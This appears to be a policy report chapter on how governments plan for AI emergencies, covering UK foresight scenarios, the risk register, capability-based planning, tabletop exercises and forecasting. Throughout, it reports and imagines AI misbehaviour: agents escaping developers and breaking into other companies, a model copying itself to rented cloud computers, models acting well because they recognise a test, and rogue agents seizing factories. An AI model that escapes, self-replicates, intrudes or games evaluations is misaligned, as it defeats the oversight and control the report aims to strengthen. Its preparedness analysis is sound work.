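The first set included events that might happen in 2025 and lead towards each future, and some of these can now be checked. Several did not happen. There was no "AI bust" in which investors fled and start-ups collapsed; according to the Government Office for Science, outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200 percent that year. War did not cut off the supply of advanced chips, and a shortage of data centres did not push developers towards narrow, specialised systems. Other events came closer to what happened. AI products from authoritarian states spread around the world, most visibly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, and competition among the leading developers produced much more capable systems.

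Most of the office's corrections make AI more capable. In the old scenario AI Disappoints, systems in 2030 still struggled with tasks of several steps and usually needed close supervision. In its successor, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, because the office no longer thought that AI could "conclusively disappoint". Scores from the two editions can't be compared, because the old AI Wild West scored 3 for capability and its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 with far more capable AI. The office also cut the safety score of its most advanced scenario from 4 to 1, partly because it had merged two scenarios into one.

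The Government Office for Science's five scenarios anticipated some alarming developments but placed them too late. Unpredictable Advanced AI described agents from open-source developers that, in the late 2020s, pirated software and hijacked other people's computers to finish their tasks. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 were instead inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Another scenario had evaluators in 2030 wondering whether an AI system behaved well because it recognised the test, a problem that researchers had already documented by early 2026. An official who had prepared for these events would have had a head start, but the scenarios were less useful for predicting when they would happen. Some of the matches are also unsurprising, since five very different stories with dozens of details will nearly always contain something that looks prescient later.

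### What the new set puts in 2029

In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the large change in capability comes "from 2029 onwards". Leading systems had some of those abilities by December 2026, six months after publication.

In the Government Office for Science's middle trajectory, which underlies Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, mathematics is one of the fields in which AI far outperforms experts. The corresponding list for Slow Burn and Open Frontier has optimisation instead, and AI in those futures remains limited at producing original insights. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026).

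AI was also writing most of the code at some leading companies. Infobae (October 2026) reported, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. The office expects agents in the middle trajectory to automate a large proportion of AI research. Anthropic (September 2026) estimated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

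Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, was further away. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

The trend in the length of tasks also suggests that 2029 may be too late a date. The office cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. These tasks took a person about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. In the middle trajectory, AI does tasks that take a month or more. A working month is about 167 hours, just under four doublings from 12 hours. Models would reach that length in early 2027 at the recent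 pace, or in about May 2028 at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months. The office rightly warns that these are tidy software tasks and that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. The calculation estimates a date for only one skill and is weak evidence about the rest of a remote worker's job.

Slow Burn is therefore still a good test of what happens if companies and the public are slow to adopt AI, but it is no longer a lower bound on what AI can do. A ministry that uses it as the mild case would be planning for systems that are weaker, at least in mathematics, than those of December 2026.

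### Scenarios with dates and characters

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, builds its scenarios mainly around whether AI automates AI research and speeds it up, and whether one actor or several control the most advanced AI. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, read like novels, with invented companies and employees, and events assigned to particular months. Each scenario comes with a list of the assumptions behind it.

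Exact dates make a scenario easy to check. In the Plateau scenario, a lack of investment and good data has almost stopped progress by late 2026, which did not happen. The British scenarios mostly describe the world in 2030, so it takes longer to find out whether they are wrong.

The think tank's set also includes the case missing from the British one. In its Take-off scenario, a Chinese company publishes the weights of superintelligent models because it fears American dominance more than misuse. A terrorist group then uses a version without safeguards to plan a biological attack, finds a laboratory that does not screen its DNA orders, and releases a virus at an airport. Intelligence agencies notice in time to ground the flights. Officials can use the story to ask which laboratories do not screen orders and who has the authority to stop flights, but stories like this also distort people's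 sense of how likely an event is.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Each added detail makes a story less probable. If each of five steps in the airport story is 70 percent likely once the previous one has occurred, the whole sequence is only about 17 percent likely. Yet people tend to judge a story by how coherent it is, and added details make it seem more coherent.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the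 second. The rule against AI-assisted outbreaks discussed earlier breaks even at 0.2 percent a year, so a shift from 0.14 to 0.47 percent would reverse the conclusion about whether it is worthwhile.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation. On this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description *A* has some strength of evidence in the person's mind, its support *s*(*A*), and the judged probability of *A* against the alternative *B* is

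*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Breaking a description into parts usually raises its total support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose "an AI catastrophe by 2035" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has 9, so the judged probability of a catastrophe is 10 percent. A workshop then discusses cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and other routes, which receive supports of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. These add up to 2.3, so the judged probability roughly doubles to 2.3 / 11.3, or about 20 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

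Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' political predictions for two decades, found the same effect in scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts about possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. After they worked through detailed scenarios, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was greater among the flexible, self-critical thinkers he called foxes, although foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research. They could imagine how each story might come true, and gave each some credit.

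This doesn't prove that the lower number is right. People who have never thought about a danger may underestimate its probability, and a scenario can correct that, but a scenario also raises estimates that weren't too low. The British exercise could have the same problem. According to the Government Office for Science, the 32 members of the public who discussed the first set in workshops found its risks easier to imagine than its benefits. The office's refusal to attach likelihoods to its scenarios therefore seems sensible. A ministry that wants both scenarios and probabilities should probably collect the probabilities first, or from different people, and require that they add up to 100 percent.

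### What the risk register leaves out

The Cabinet Office, by contrast, does estimate likelihoods. For its secret National Security Risk Assessment, officials choose a "reasonable worst case" for each risk, estimate its likelihood and impact, and place it on a grid. They publish a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The grid helps ministers compare risks such as floods and terrorism, but it includes only risks that have qualified for inclusion.

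Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Since 2022, however, officials have looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. They still look only two years ahead for malicious acts, which would include an AI-assisted attack. If officials needed four years to prepare for such an attack, the assessment would include it two years too late.

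The floor may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. In the expert survey used earlier for the outbreak example, even the lower quartile was 0.005 percent a year, or 1 in 20,000, five times the floor. It is harder for officials to settle on an estimate, because those from the middle half of the experts spanned a factor of 200.

AI also fits awkwardly into the government's classification of risks. The 2025 edition of the register, which Mengesha and colleagues used in August 2026, covers acute risks, meaning distinct events that call for an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that gradually wears down the economy or national security, and analyses it separately. This makes sense for disinformation or job losses, but much less for an agent's escape from a laboratory, which would be a distinct event.

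The register covers some AI catastrophes indirectly, because its entries for cyberattacks on infrastructure, pandemics and attacks with biological agents apply whether or not AI plays a part. No entry covers loss of control, so if a developer reported that a model had copied itself to computers abroad, officials could not use the register to find the responsible department.

British planning for influenza shows the danger of relying on a correct ranking. A flu pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had identified roughly the right kind of disaster, but they planned for flu in particular. The 2017 register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and only about 100 from a new infectious disease. The national strategy assumed that stopping the spread would be impossible, and the country had little capacity for mass testing or contact tracing when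 COVID-19 arrived. Mengesha and colleagues stress that planners had also failed to allow for transmission by people without symptoms. An official review by the Royal Academy of Engineering later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks interact.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A register could correctly rank AI-assisted biological attack near the top but describe it as a novice questioning a commercial chatbot. The government might then rely on the chatbot's filters, which would be useless against someone with an open-weight model.

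### From scenarios to capabilities

Capability-based planning starts with what a government would need to be able to do. Defence ministries have long used it because they can't know which war they will fight. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security published a list of the capabilities the country needed for emergencies, based on 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, so the list heavily emphasised capabilities for dealing with it. The scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

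Britain has a similar process, the National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 the Cabinet Office used it to assess all 23 of the country's response capabilities and for the first time had a red team challenge the results. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment is currently the only way the British government prepares for acute AI emergencies, but it lacks a set of AI scenarios to work from. They have proposed a way to develop these scenarios.

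The researchers chose four classes of danger: loss of control, AI-assisted biological harm, AI-assisted cyber harm, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each class, they set three questions in advance, each with two possible answers. For biology, the questions were whether someone intends the outcome, whether the actor has the authority to use the capability, and whether access to it is concentrated or widespread. The researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They sought variety and ignored likelihood, but when several scenarios fitted a combination, they took the most severe. The resulting library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers).

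The list contains 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model or containing the computing power it runs on. Raters judge every capability in every scenario. They screen it with three yes-or-no questions: does the scenario create a need for the capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? They also rate, on separate three-point scales, how much the capability would help and how much its use would harm others.

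One of their illustrations is a global catastrophe short of human extinction, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose the model does this on Monday, the developer notices on Wednesday and the government hears on Friday. The raters consider the earliest moment when a government would know of the need, agree to act and be able to reach the target, which is Friday. Using invented ratings, cutting off the rented computers gets the top score for effectiveness because it is needed, has no substitute and could end the crisis. It gets the middle score for harm because it also interrupts the work of innocent customers. Officials could not improvise the cutoff over a weekend without a legal power and the right telephone numbers.

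The ratings do not depend on the government's priorities, which the government applies afterwards through a decision rule. Each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies that rule.

| Decision rule | What the capability must do in a scenario | Does the cloud cut-off qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe harm to others | Yes |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe harm to others | Yes |
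| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort | No |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute | Yes |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, in existential scenarios only | No |

As in robust decision making, nobody has to agree on probabilities first. In the pilot, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost every rule. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32 percent and ranked first. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if this pattern held up in a full study, a government could start work before settling its attitude to risk.

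That conclusion is weakened by the overlap between the rules. Four of the five require only that a capability help at least partly, and broad activities such as coordination do that in nearly any crisis. Only the fifth, which sets a higher standard for effectiveness, changed the order. The design of the rules may therefore explain the stable ranking as much as the nature of AI emergencies does.

The researchers judged that governments could not improvise most of the capabilities in time. The gap was wider for loss of control (62 percent) than for biological (38 percent) or cyber emergencies (36 percent), where existing institutions can do part of the work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated were indispensable, so a government with 11 of those 12 might still fail. They also found that preparing for existential scenarios on top of global catastrophes added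 only one family of capabilities, the containment of models, deployed systems, computing power and infrastructure. If a fuller study confirms this, preparing for the very worst cases might require few additional capabilities.

These results rest on very little data. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking outside experts. Rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would require up to five judgments for each of 1,820 pairs, or up to about 9,000 judgments per rater. They tried using language models as additional raters, but say the models would first need to be checked against experts. They treat their specific rankings as tentative and present the pilot as a demonstration.

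A larger panel would not fix every weakness of the method. Because all scenarios have the same weight, the result depends on which ones are in the library, as it did with the terrorism scenarios in the United States. A cyberattack that might happen next year counts as much as a takeover that many experts think impossible. Adding weights would bring back the dispute over probabilities that the method was meant to avoid. The ratings are also based on a generically competent government, so each country would have to find out separately what it can do. And the method ranks priorities but does not set a budget or a start date.

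The researchers also compared their library with the five British scenarios. Each emergency in it could occur in at least two of them, which the researchers take as a sign that the government can't dismiss the resulting needs as outside the range of futures it has itself called possible. But most of the emergencies couldn't occur in the Slow Burn scenario, and the library as a whole fits Take-Off better. Whether the list deserves a large budget still depends partly on which scenario one expects.

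Some of the preparations would cost little. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking now whether officials have working contacts with AI developers, their suppliers and allied regulators. Governments built such networks only after the emergency had begun in the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers could find no British body responsible for working out, across departments, which capabilities an AI emergency would require.

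## Crisis exercises with officials

In a tabletop exercise, officials find out whether they have the capabilities that planners list. A facilitator describes a fictional crisis, and the participants, playing ministers or agency heads, have to agree on a response. They only talk, so sessions are easy to repeat. At RAND, Girven counted 52 sessions on advanced AI in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time.

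### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND adapted these sessions from its older "Day After" method. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but needn't imitate the person who holds it. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, who chairs the meeting.

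The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything it doesn't mention stays as it is today. In the first turn, an expert briefs the participants on the crisis and answers their questions. The participants then discuss their goals, their options and the side effects to expect, and settle on advice for the president. In the second turn, the expert brings news, usually bad, and the participants have to advise again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first advice.

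Some sessions end with "backcasting", in which the participants work back from the crisis to identify what somebody should have prepared and the latest date they could have started. Suppose they want to disconnect a data centre where a hostile program is running. The legislature must already have given someone the legal power to order it. The agency needs an up-to-date list that shows who owns the building. Hospitals that store their records there must have made copies elsewhere months before.

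Note-takers record the discussion. Analysts later identify the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished someone had written.

RAND's team started from the premise that the effects of advanced AI are too uncertain for the US government to manage mainly through laws passed in advance, and that policy will develop through crises. This limits what the sessions can reveal about regulation, because prevention has already failed when the first turn begins and participants never learn whether a test before release would have stopped the crisis. Only backcasting deals with prevention, and not every session included it.

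### When nobody knows who attacked

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. During the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

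Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with small changes between runs. The participants' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China, and if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

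Participants therefore looked for what they called "no-regret" options, steps that would be right whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The label overstates the case for isolating data centres, which would also cut off innocent customers. Participants also said they did not know how much their emergency measures would hurt the economy.

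In all four sessions, participants wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk or whether anyone could shut down only those. For infrastructure, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed to coordinate any response.

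Fifty people took part in the four sessions, but only 17 were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Of the 12 participants in the third session, nine were junior analysts and only one had government experience. Agreement across all four sessions is therefore better evidence of what security analysts think than of what a cabinet would do.

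The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, used a more ambiguous opening. Its *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They later saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and had to consider whether the laboratory had created artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at practically all intellectual work. The deaths in Robot Insurgency at least establish that something has happened, whereas a government may have only the developer's word about an incident inside a laboratory.

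### When the state has backed the model

That dependence was a central problem in three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila organised in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the scenario. The crisis begins when criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same capabilities, open weights and few safeguards.

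Officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem for the cybersecurity agencies, because nobody had set a threshold in advance. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, which might have been biased. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had supervised it badly, and weakening a company the government regarded as a strategic asset.

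The officials also lacked a basic survey of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. International negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The officials were more definite about public communication, and judged specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk to be more useful than a general warning or silence.

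The second turn is more instructive for anyone writing rules on AI models. In the first turn, a government can press FlowGPT's developer to tighten its filters or close accounts, and threaten to withdraw funding. In the second, it has no such influence, so a government that had prepared only to deal with its own developer would have to make a new plan in the middle of the crisis.

One session in each country is too few to show whether the Germans and the French really differ. But senior officials took part in every session, so the sessions are better evidence of gaps in government than Robot Insurgency is.

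Developers can also take part in exercises. In June 2024, US officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms simulated an attack on a critical AI system, the first joint exercise of its kind (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Participants said that such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack. Joint exercises give officials working contacts at the companies, but staff may be less frank about their company's weaknesses in front of a regulator.

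### Biological scenarios

RAND has run its biological scenario more often. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create. It causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

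The participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI merely amplified existing biological threats or fundamentally changed them, and whether they thought it was more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. They also saw a conflict between security and scientific and commercial progress. Their first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against any outbreak, natural or not.

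This ranking does not show that controls on models are a poor investment, because people who meet after a virus has escaped will naturally want to know where it is spreading. A year before the release, the same people might have put misuse filters or the screening of DNA orders first. An earlier simulation at the Munich Security Conference also began with a spreading virus, in that case one engineered with AI. FP Analytics (2024) reports that the 24 senior leaders who took part saw an urgent need for coordinated action, investment and regulation. That conclusion is too broad to help choose between measures such as misuse filters and DNA screening.

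### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a one-day scenario workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Unlike a crisis game, it had no timed turns. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the workshop's five scenarios for 2030 in *AI National Security Scenarios*. In the first, AI progress stalls, and in the second, AI approaches human ability. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at most or all mental work. In one of these, rivals each control a superintelligence, in another a single actor controls the only one, and in another nobody controls it.

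Participants asked for agreed measurements of AI capabilities, each tied to a response, incident reports like those in aviation, and laws that set out principles and leave the details to be adapted as the technology changes. Those who discussed an uncontrolled superintelligence expected events to move faster than governments could make decisions. They considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and recognised that this would cause mass starvation.

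One participant said the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. In the European sessions, the government lost influence as a capable model spread, which suggests the opposite. Both can be true, because one actor can seize power more easily when few others have the technology, while wider access makes it easier for criminals to get the tools. A rule that limits powerful models to a few vetted companies reduces the danger from criminals but may increase the danger that one actor seizes power.

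Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort possible policies into "no regrets" actions, which are useful in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one future. They recommend starting on both because the stakes are high and AI could advance suddenly. The necessary bets range from retraining workers to the ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating superintelligence, so a government following this advice would still have to decide where to begin.

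### Preparations that the exercises imply

Participants in different countries faced different scenarios but ran into many of the same obstacles, most of which a government can reduce beforehand. RAND's other report on the subject, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), reaches similar conclusions.

The first step in preparing is to define in writing when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. IST's *Q&A* (2026) introduces one proposal with five levels of severity. *Robot Insurgency* suggests defining the threshold by effects, since the cause may be unknown for days. For instance, a decree might declare an emergency when hospitals in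 two regions lose their computer systems on the same day. For loss of control, a trigger based on effects could come too late, because containment may fail once an AI system has gained significant resources. A second trigger could apply when a developer can't account for every running copy of a model, even if nobody has been harmed.

Governments also need information that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory incident reports, and recommend protected channels for employees who want to disclose a danger. The European officials wanted their own technical experts to evaluate models. A state that funds a developer or buys its products can require access for those experts in the contract, without passing a law. None of this helps if the developer doesn't know what has happened. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS,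 2026) cites evidence that OpenAI learned of its agents' July escape only about a week later, when the company they had attacked described it publicly. A reporting duty should therefore also cover victims and the companies that rent out computing power.

A ministry's lawyers can check who may order each emergency measure that participants asked for. CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about such authorities. A law on disconnecting data centres or robots would need to specify who gives the order, how long it lasts, who compensates innocent customers and how a court can review it. Participants in two of the RAND sessions worried that built-in shutdown switches could threaten security and civil rights, which is a reason for a legislature to debate the switches before an emergency. Using the power in practice would also require a register of the machines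 and agreements with their makers, many of whom are abroad.

Officials are more likely to use such a power if they know the country can get through the shutdown. Stocks of food and medicine, manual controls for power stations and a communications network separate from the internet therefore make an order to disconnect more credible. They also limit the damage if the order comes too late.

Diplomatic preparation takes longest because it needs a willing partner. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and RAND's analysts list a back channel, set up in advance, among the capabilities to develop. Officials could use it to agree on how to report an escaped agent and what evidence would convince the other side that the escape was not a disguised attack. The two governments would still be suspicious of each other, but they would have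 discussed the subject before an attack happened.

In the second turn of the European exercise, the only remaining response to the open-weight model is to defend the possible targets. Participants wanted national agencies to review in advance how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attack, and a ministry can order that review now.

In *AI emergency preparedness*, a paper on the US federal government, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic agencies already prepare for threats whose nature and timing they don't know. Existing agencies could therefore do much of the work of preparing for AI emergencies, provided that someone tells them they are responsible for it.

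### What a session can and cannot prove

The most reliable findings from an exercise are those that can be checked afterwards. If senior officials cannot name the law that lets them disconnect a data centre, a lawyer can check the next morning whether one exists. Nobody can check in the same way whether a participant who promised to telephone Beijing would do so in a real crisis.

Exercises do not show how likely a scenario is. AI agents took over factories in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because the designers had scripted it. They chose loss of control because it could be very large in scale, though they acknowledged that it is unclear how it might happen. The funders of RAND's programme include the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both long concerned about catastrophic AI risks. RAND states that donors do not influence its findings. Even so, the choice of scenarios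 determines which shortages participants will notice, and a programme with other interests might have rehearsed a collapse of the AI industry.

A two-hour meeting also leaves out most of what makes a real decision hard. Participants face no threats of lawsuits or leaks to the press, and they don't have to live with the consequences. RAND's team invited many of them because they worked on AI or were interested in it, and real ministers may know much less. Participants' existing opinions also shape the results. In Ottawa, the group that discussed a superintelligence under Chinese control found no benefits, and one member called it the worst thing that could happen. The group learned nothing about how such a system would behave, because its conclusions followed from what members already thought of China.

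Smith and colleagues plan to improve the exercises by repeating a scenario and giving the new groups something that earlier groups had wanted, such as the ability to identify an attacker quickly. If the new groups make the same choices as the earlier ones, that ability may be less useful than it seemed. With enough sessions, and with the ability randomly assigned to groups, this would be close to an experiment, though it would test only decisions made in a game.

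### Whether governments use the lessons

Pandemic exercises are a harsher test, because a real pandemic followed them. In October 2016 Public Health England ran Exercise Cygnus for three days, with more than 950 participants from ministries, the health service and local emergency groups. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population. The exercise report, completed in 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons.

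One of these concerned care homes. Local officials doubted that social care could take in the patients hospitals would need to discharge. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, many of them untested for the coronavirus. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. Officials had paused much of the work so that they could plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Even completing all 22 recommendations, which were written for influenza, would not have been enough against a coronavirus.

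Officials did make one useful preparation after Cygnus, which was to draft an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic. In March 2020 the government turned it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week. Ministers got the powers they wanted in time, but members of Parliament had only those few days to examine them. A draft law on AI emergencies would be better if the government published it while there was still time to debate it.

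Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with 12 states and more than 100 other organisations. In its scenario, an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The department's draft report, from October 2019, described confusion about which federal agency was in charge, unclear legal authorities, and shortages of money and of domestic capacity to make protective equipment. Many of these problems recurred within six months in the response to COVID-19, and in March 2020 the White House moved leadership of that response from the health department to the emergency management agency.

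Five months was too short to build factories, so the shortage of masks is weak evidence that officials ignored Crimson Contagion. Settling who was in charge, however, needed only a decision. The White House later cited an executive order on influenza vaccines as its response to the exercise, but the order could not help against a coronavirus.

Both governments kept their reports from the public until the pandemic had begun, so outsiders could not press for the work to be finished. RAND publishes its findings, but no ministry has to act on them. An official who commissions an AI exercise could give each recommendation an owner and a deadline, and have auditors report to the legislature on those that have not been carried out.

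AI companies also expect prepared drafts to matter. Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately rehearsing for the political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said it works through a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies' planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, and executives hope to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

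Legislators will need the companies' technical knowledge, but the companies have an obvious interest in what the legislation says. If only the companies have a finished draft bill in the week after an attack, Congress may well adopt most of it. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, though the exercises cannot confirm this.

### When scenarios stand in for evidence

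Years before these AI exercises, Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, criticised similar stories about cyberwar in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013). Politicians and officials had warned for decades of attacks that would black out cities and bring down society. Lawson argued that people had begun to treat these hypothetical scenarios as evidence, although nothing like them had occurred. In Cyber ShockWave, for example, a 2010 exercise, former US officials faced an attack that spread from mobile phones to the electricity grid. CNN presented the invented attack as a warning, broadcasting the exercise under the title "We Were Warned".

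Lawson also compared the stories with past blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities in the Second World War, when most people did not panic and societies held together better than planners had expected. He feared that doom scenarios would distract from common threats such as theft and espionage, and would encourage military and centralised responses where local resilience would work better.

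RAND's designers can reasonably say that they use scenarios to examine the government's readiness, without claiming that the attack will happen. But a minister who hears that senior officials "lost control" of a simulated AI may remember this as a finding about AI rather than about the government's readiness. The research on detailed stories suggests that participants may also leave with a higher estimate of the danger.

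The events of 2026 weaken Lawson's objection in one respect. AI agents have now escaped from their developers' test environments and broken into companies, so the first steps of some scenarios have happened. Nobody has seen the later steps, in which agents spread worldwide and seize factories, and the early incidents do not show that they would follow.

His historical evidence is also stronger on public behavior than on technical recovery. People kept going to work even though bombers returned night after night, so the possibility that an AI attacker would persist is not a reason to reject that evidence. But a population can stay calm while engineers are unable to restart a power grid with corrupted control software. Participants in the RAND sessions asked for backup systems to address that danger, which is close to the resilience that Lawson recommends. Officials can take account of his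 warning by listing the powers and equipment they lacked in the exercise in one document, and using other evidence to assess how likely such an attack is in another.

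## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Most of the evidence on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is opinion. Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they ask specialists and skilled forecasters for probabilities. The published answers range from a small fraction of 1 percent to more than 20 percent, partly because the researchers asked about different things.

### Collecting and combining probabilities

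People who give a single number tend to be too sure of it. The IDEA protocol, an interview method, is meant to reduce this overconfidence. An expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally says how likely the true value is to lie in that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the protocol within a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague, and the reasons sometimes reveal that two people understood the question differently.

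The researchers then have to pool the answers. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, published three probabilities for an accidental biological or chemical disaster: 10, 2 and 0.8 percent. Their arithmetic mean is 4.3 percent and their median is 2 percent. Samotsvety arrived at 2.6 percent by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures instead of adding them and so gives the highest answer less weight.

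The choice between median and mean can matter far more with larger panels. If nine experts say 0.1 percent and a tenth says 50 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 5 percent. Almost all of that mean comes from the tenth expert, whose estimate has no effect on the median.

### Scoring a forecast

To find out who forecasts well, organisers wait for the outcomes and calculate a score. A common one is the Brier score:

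(probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In 2022, for example, a group of superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' is 0.835. If the AI systems had failed, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007.

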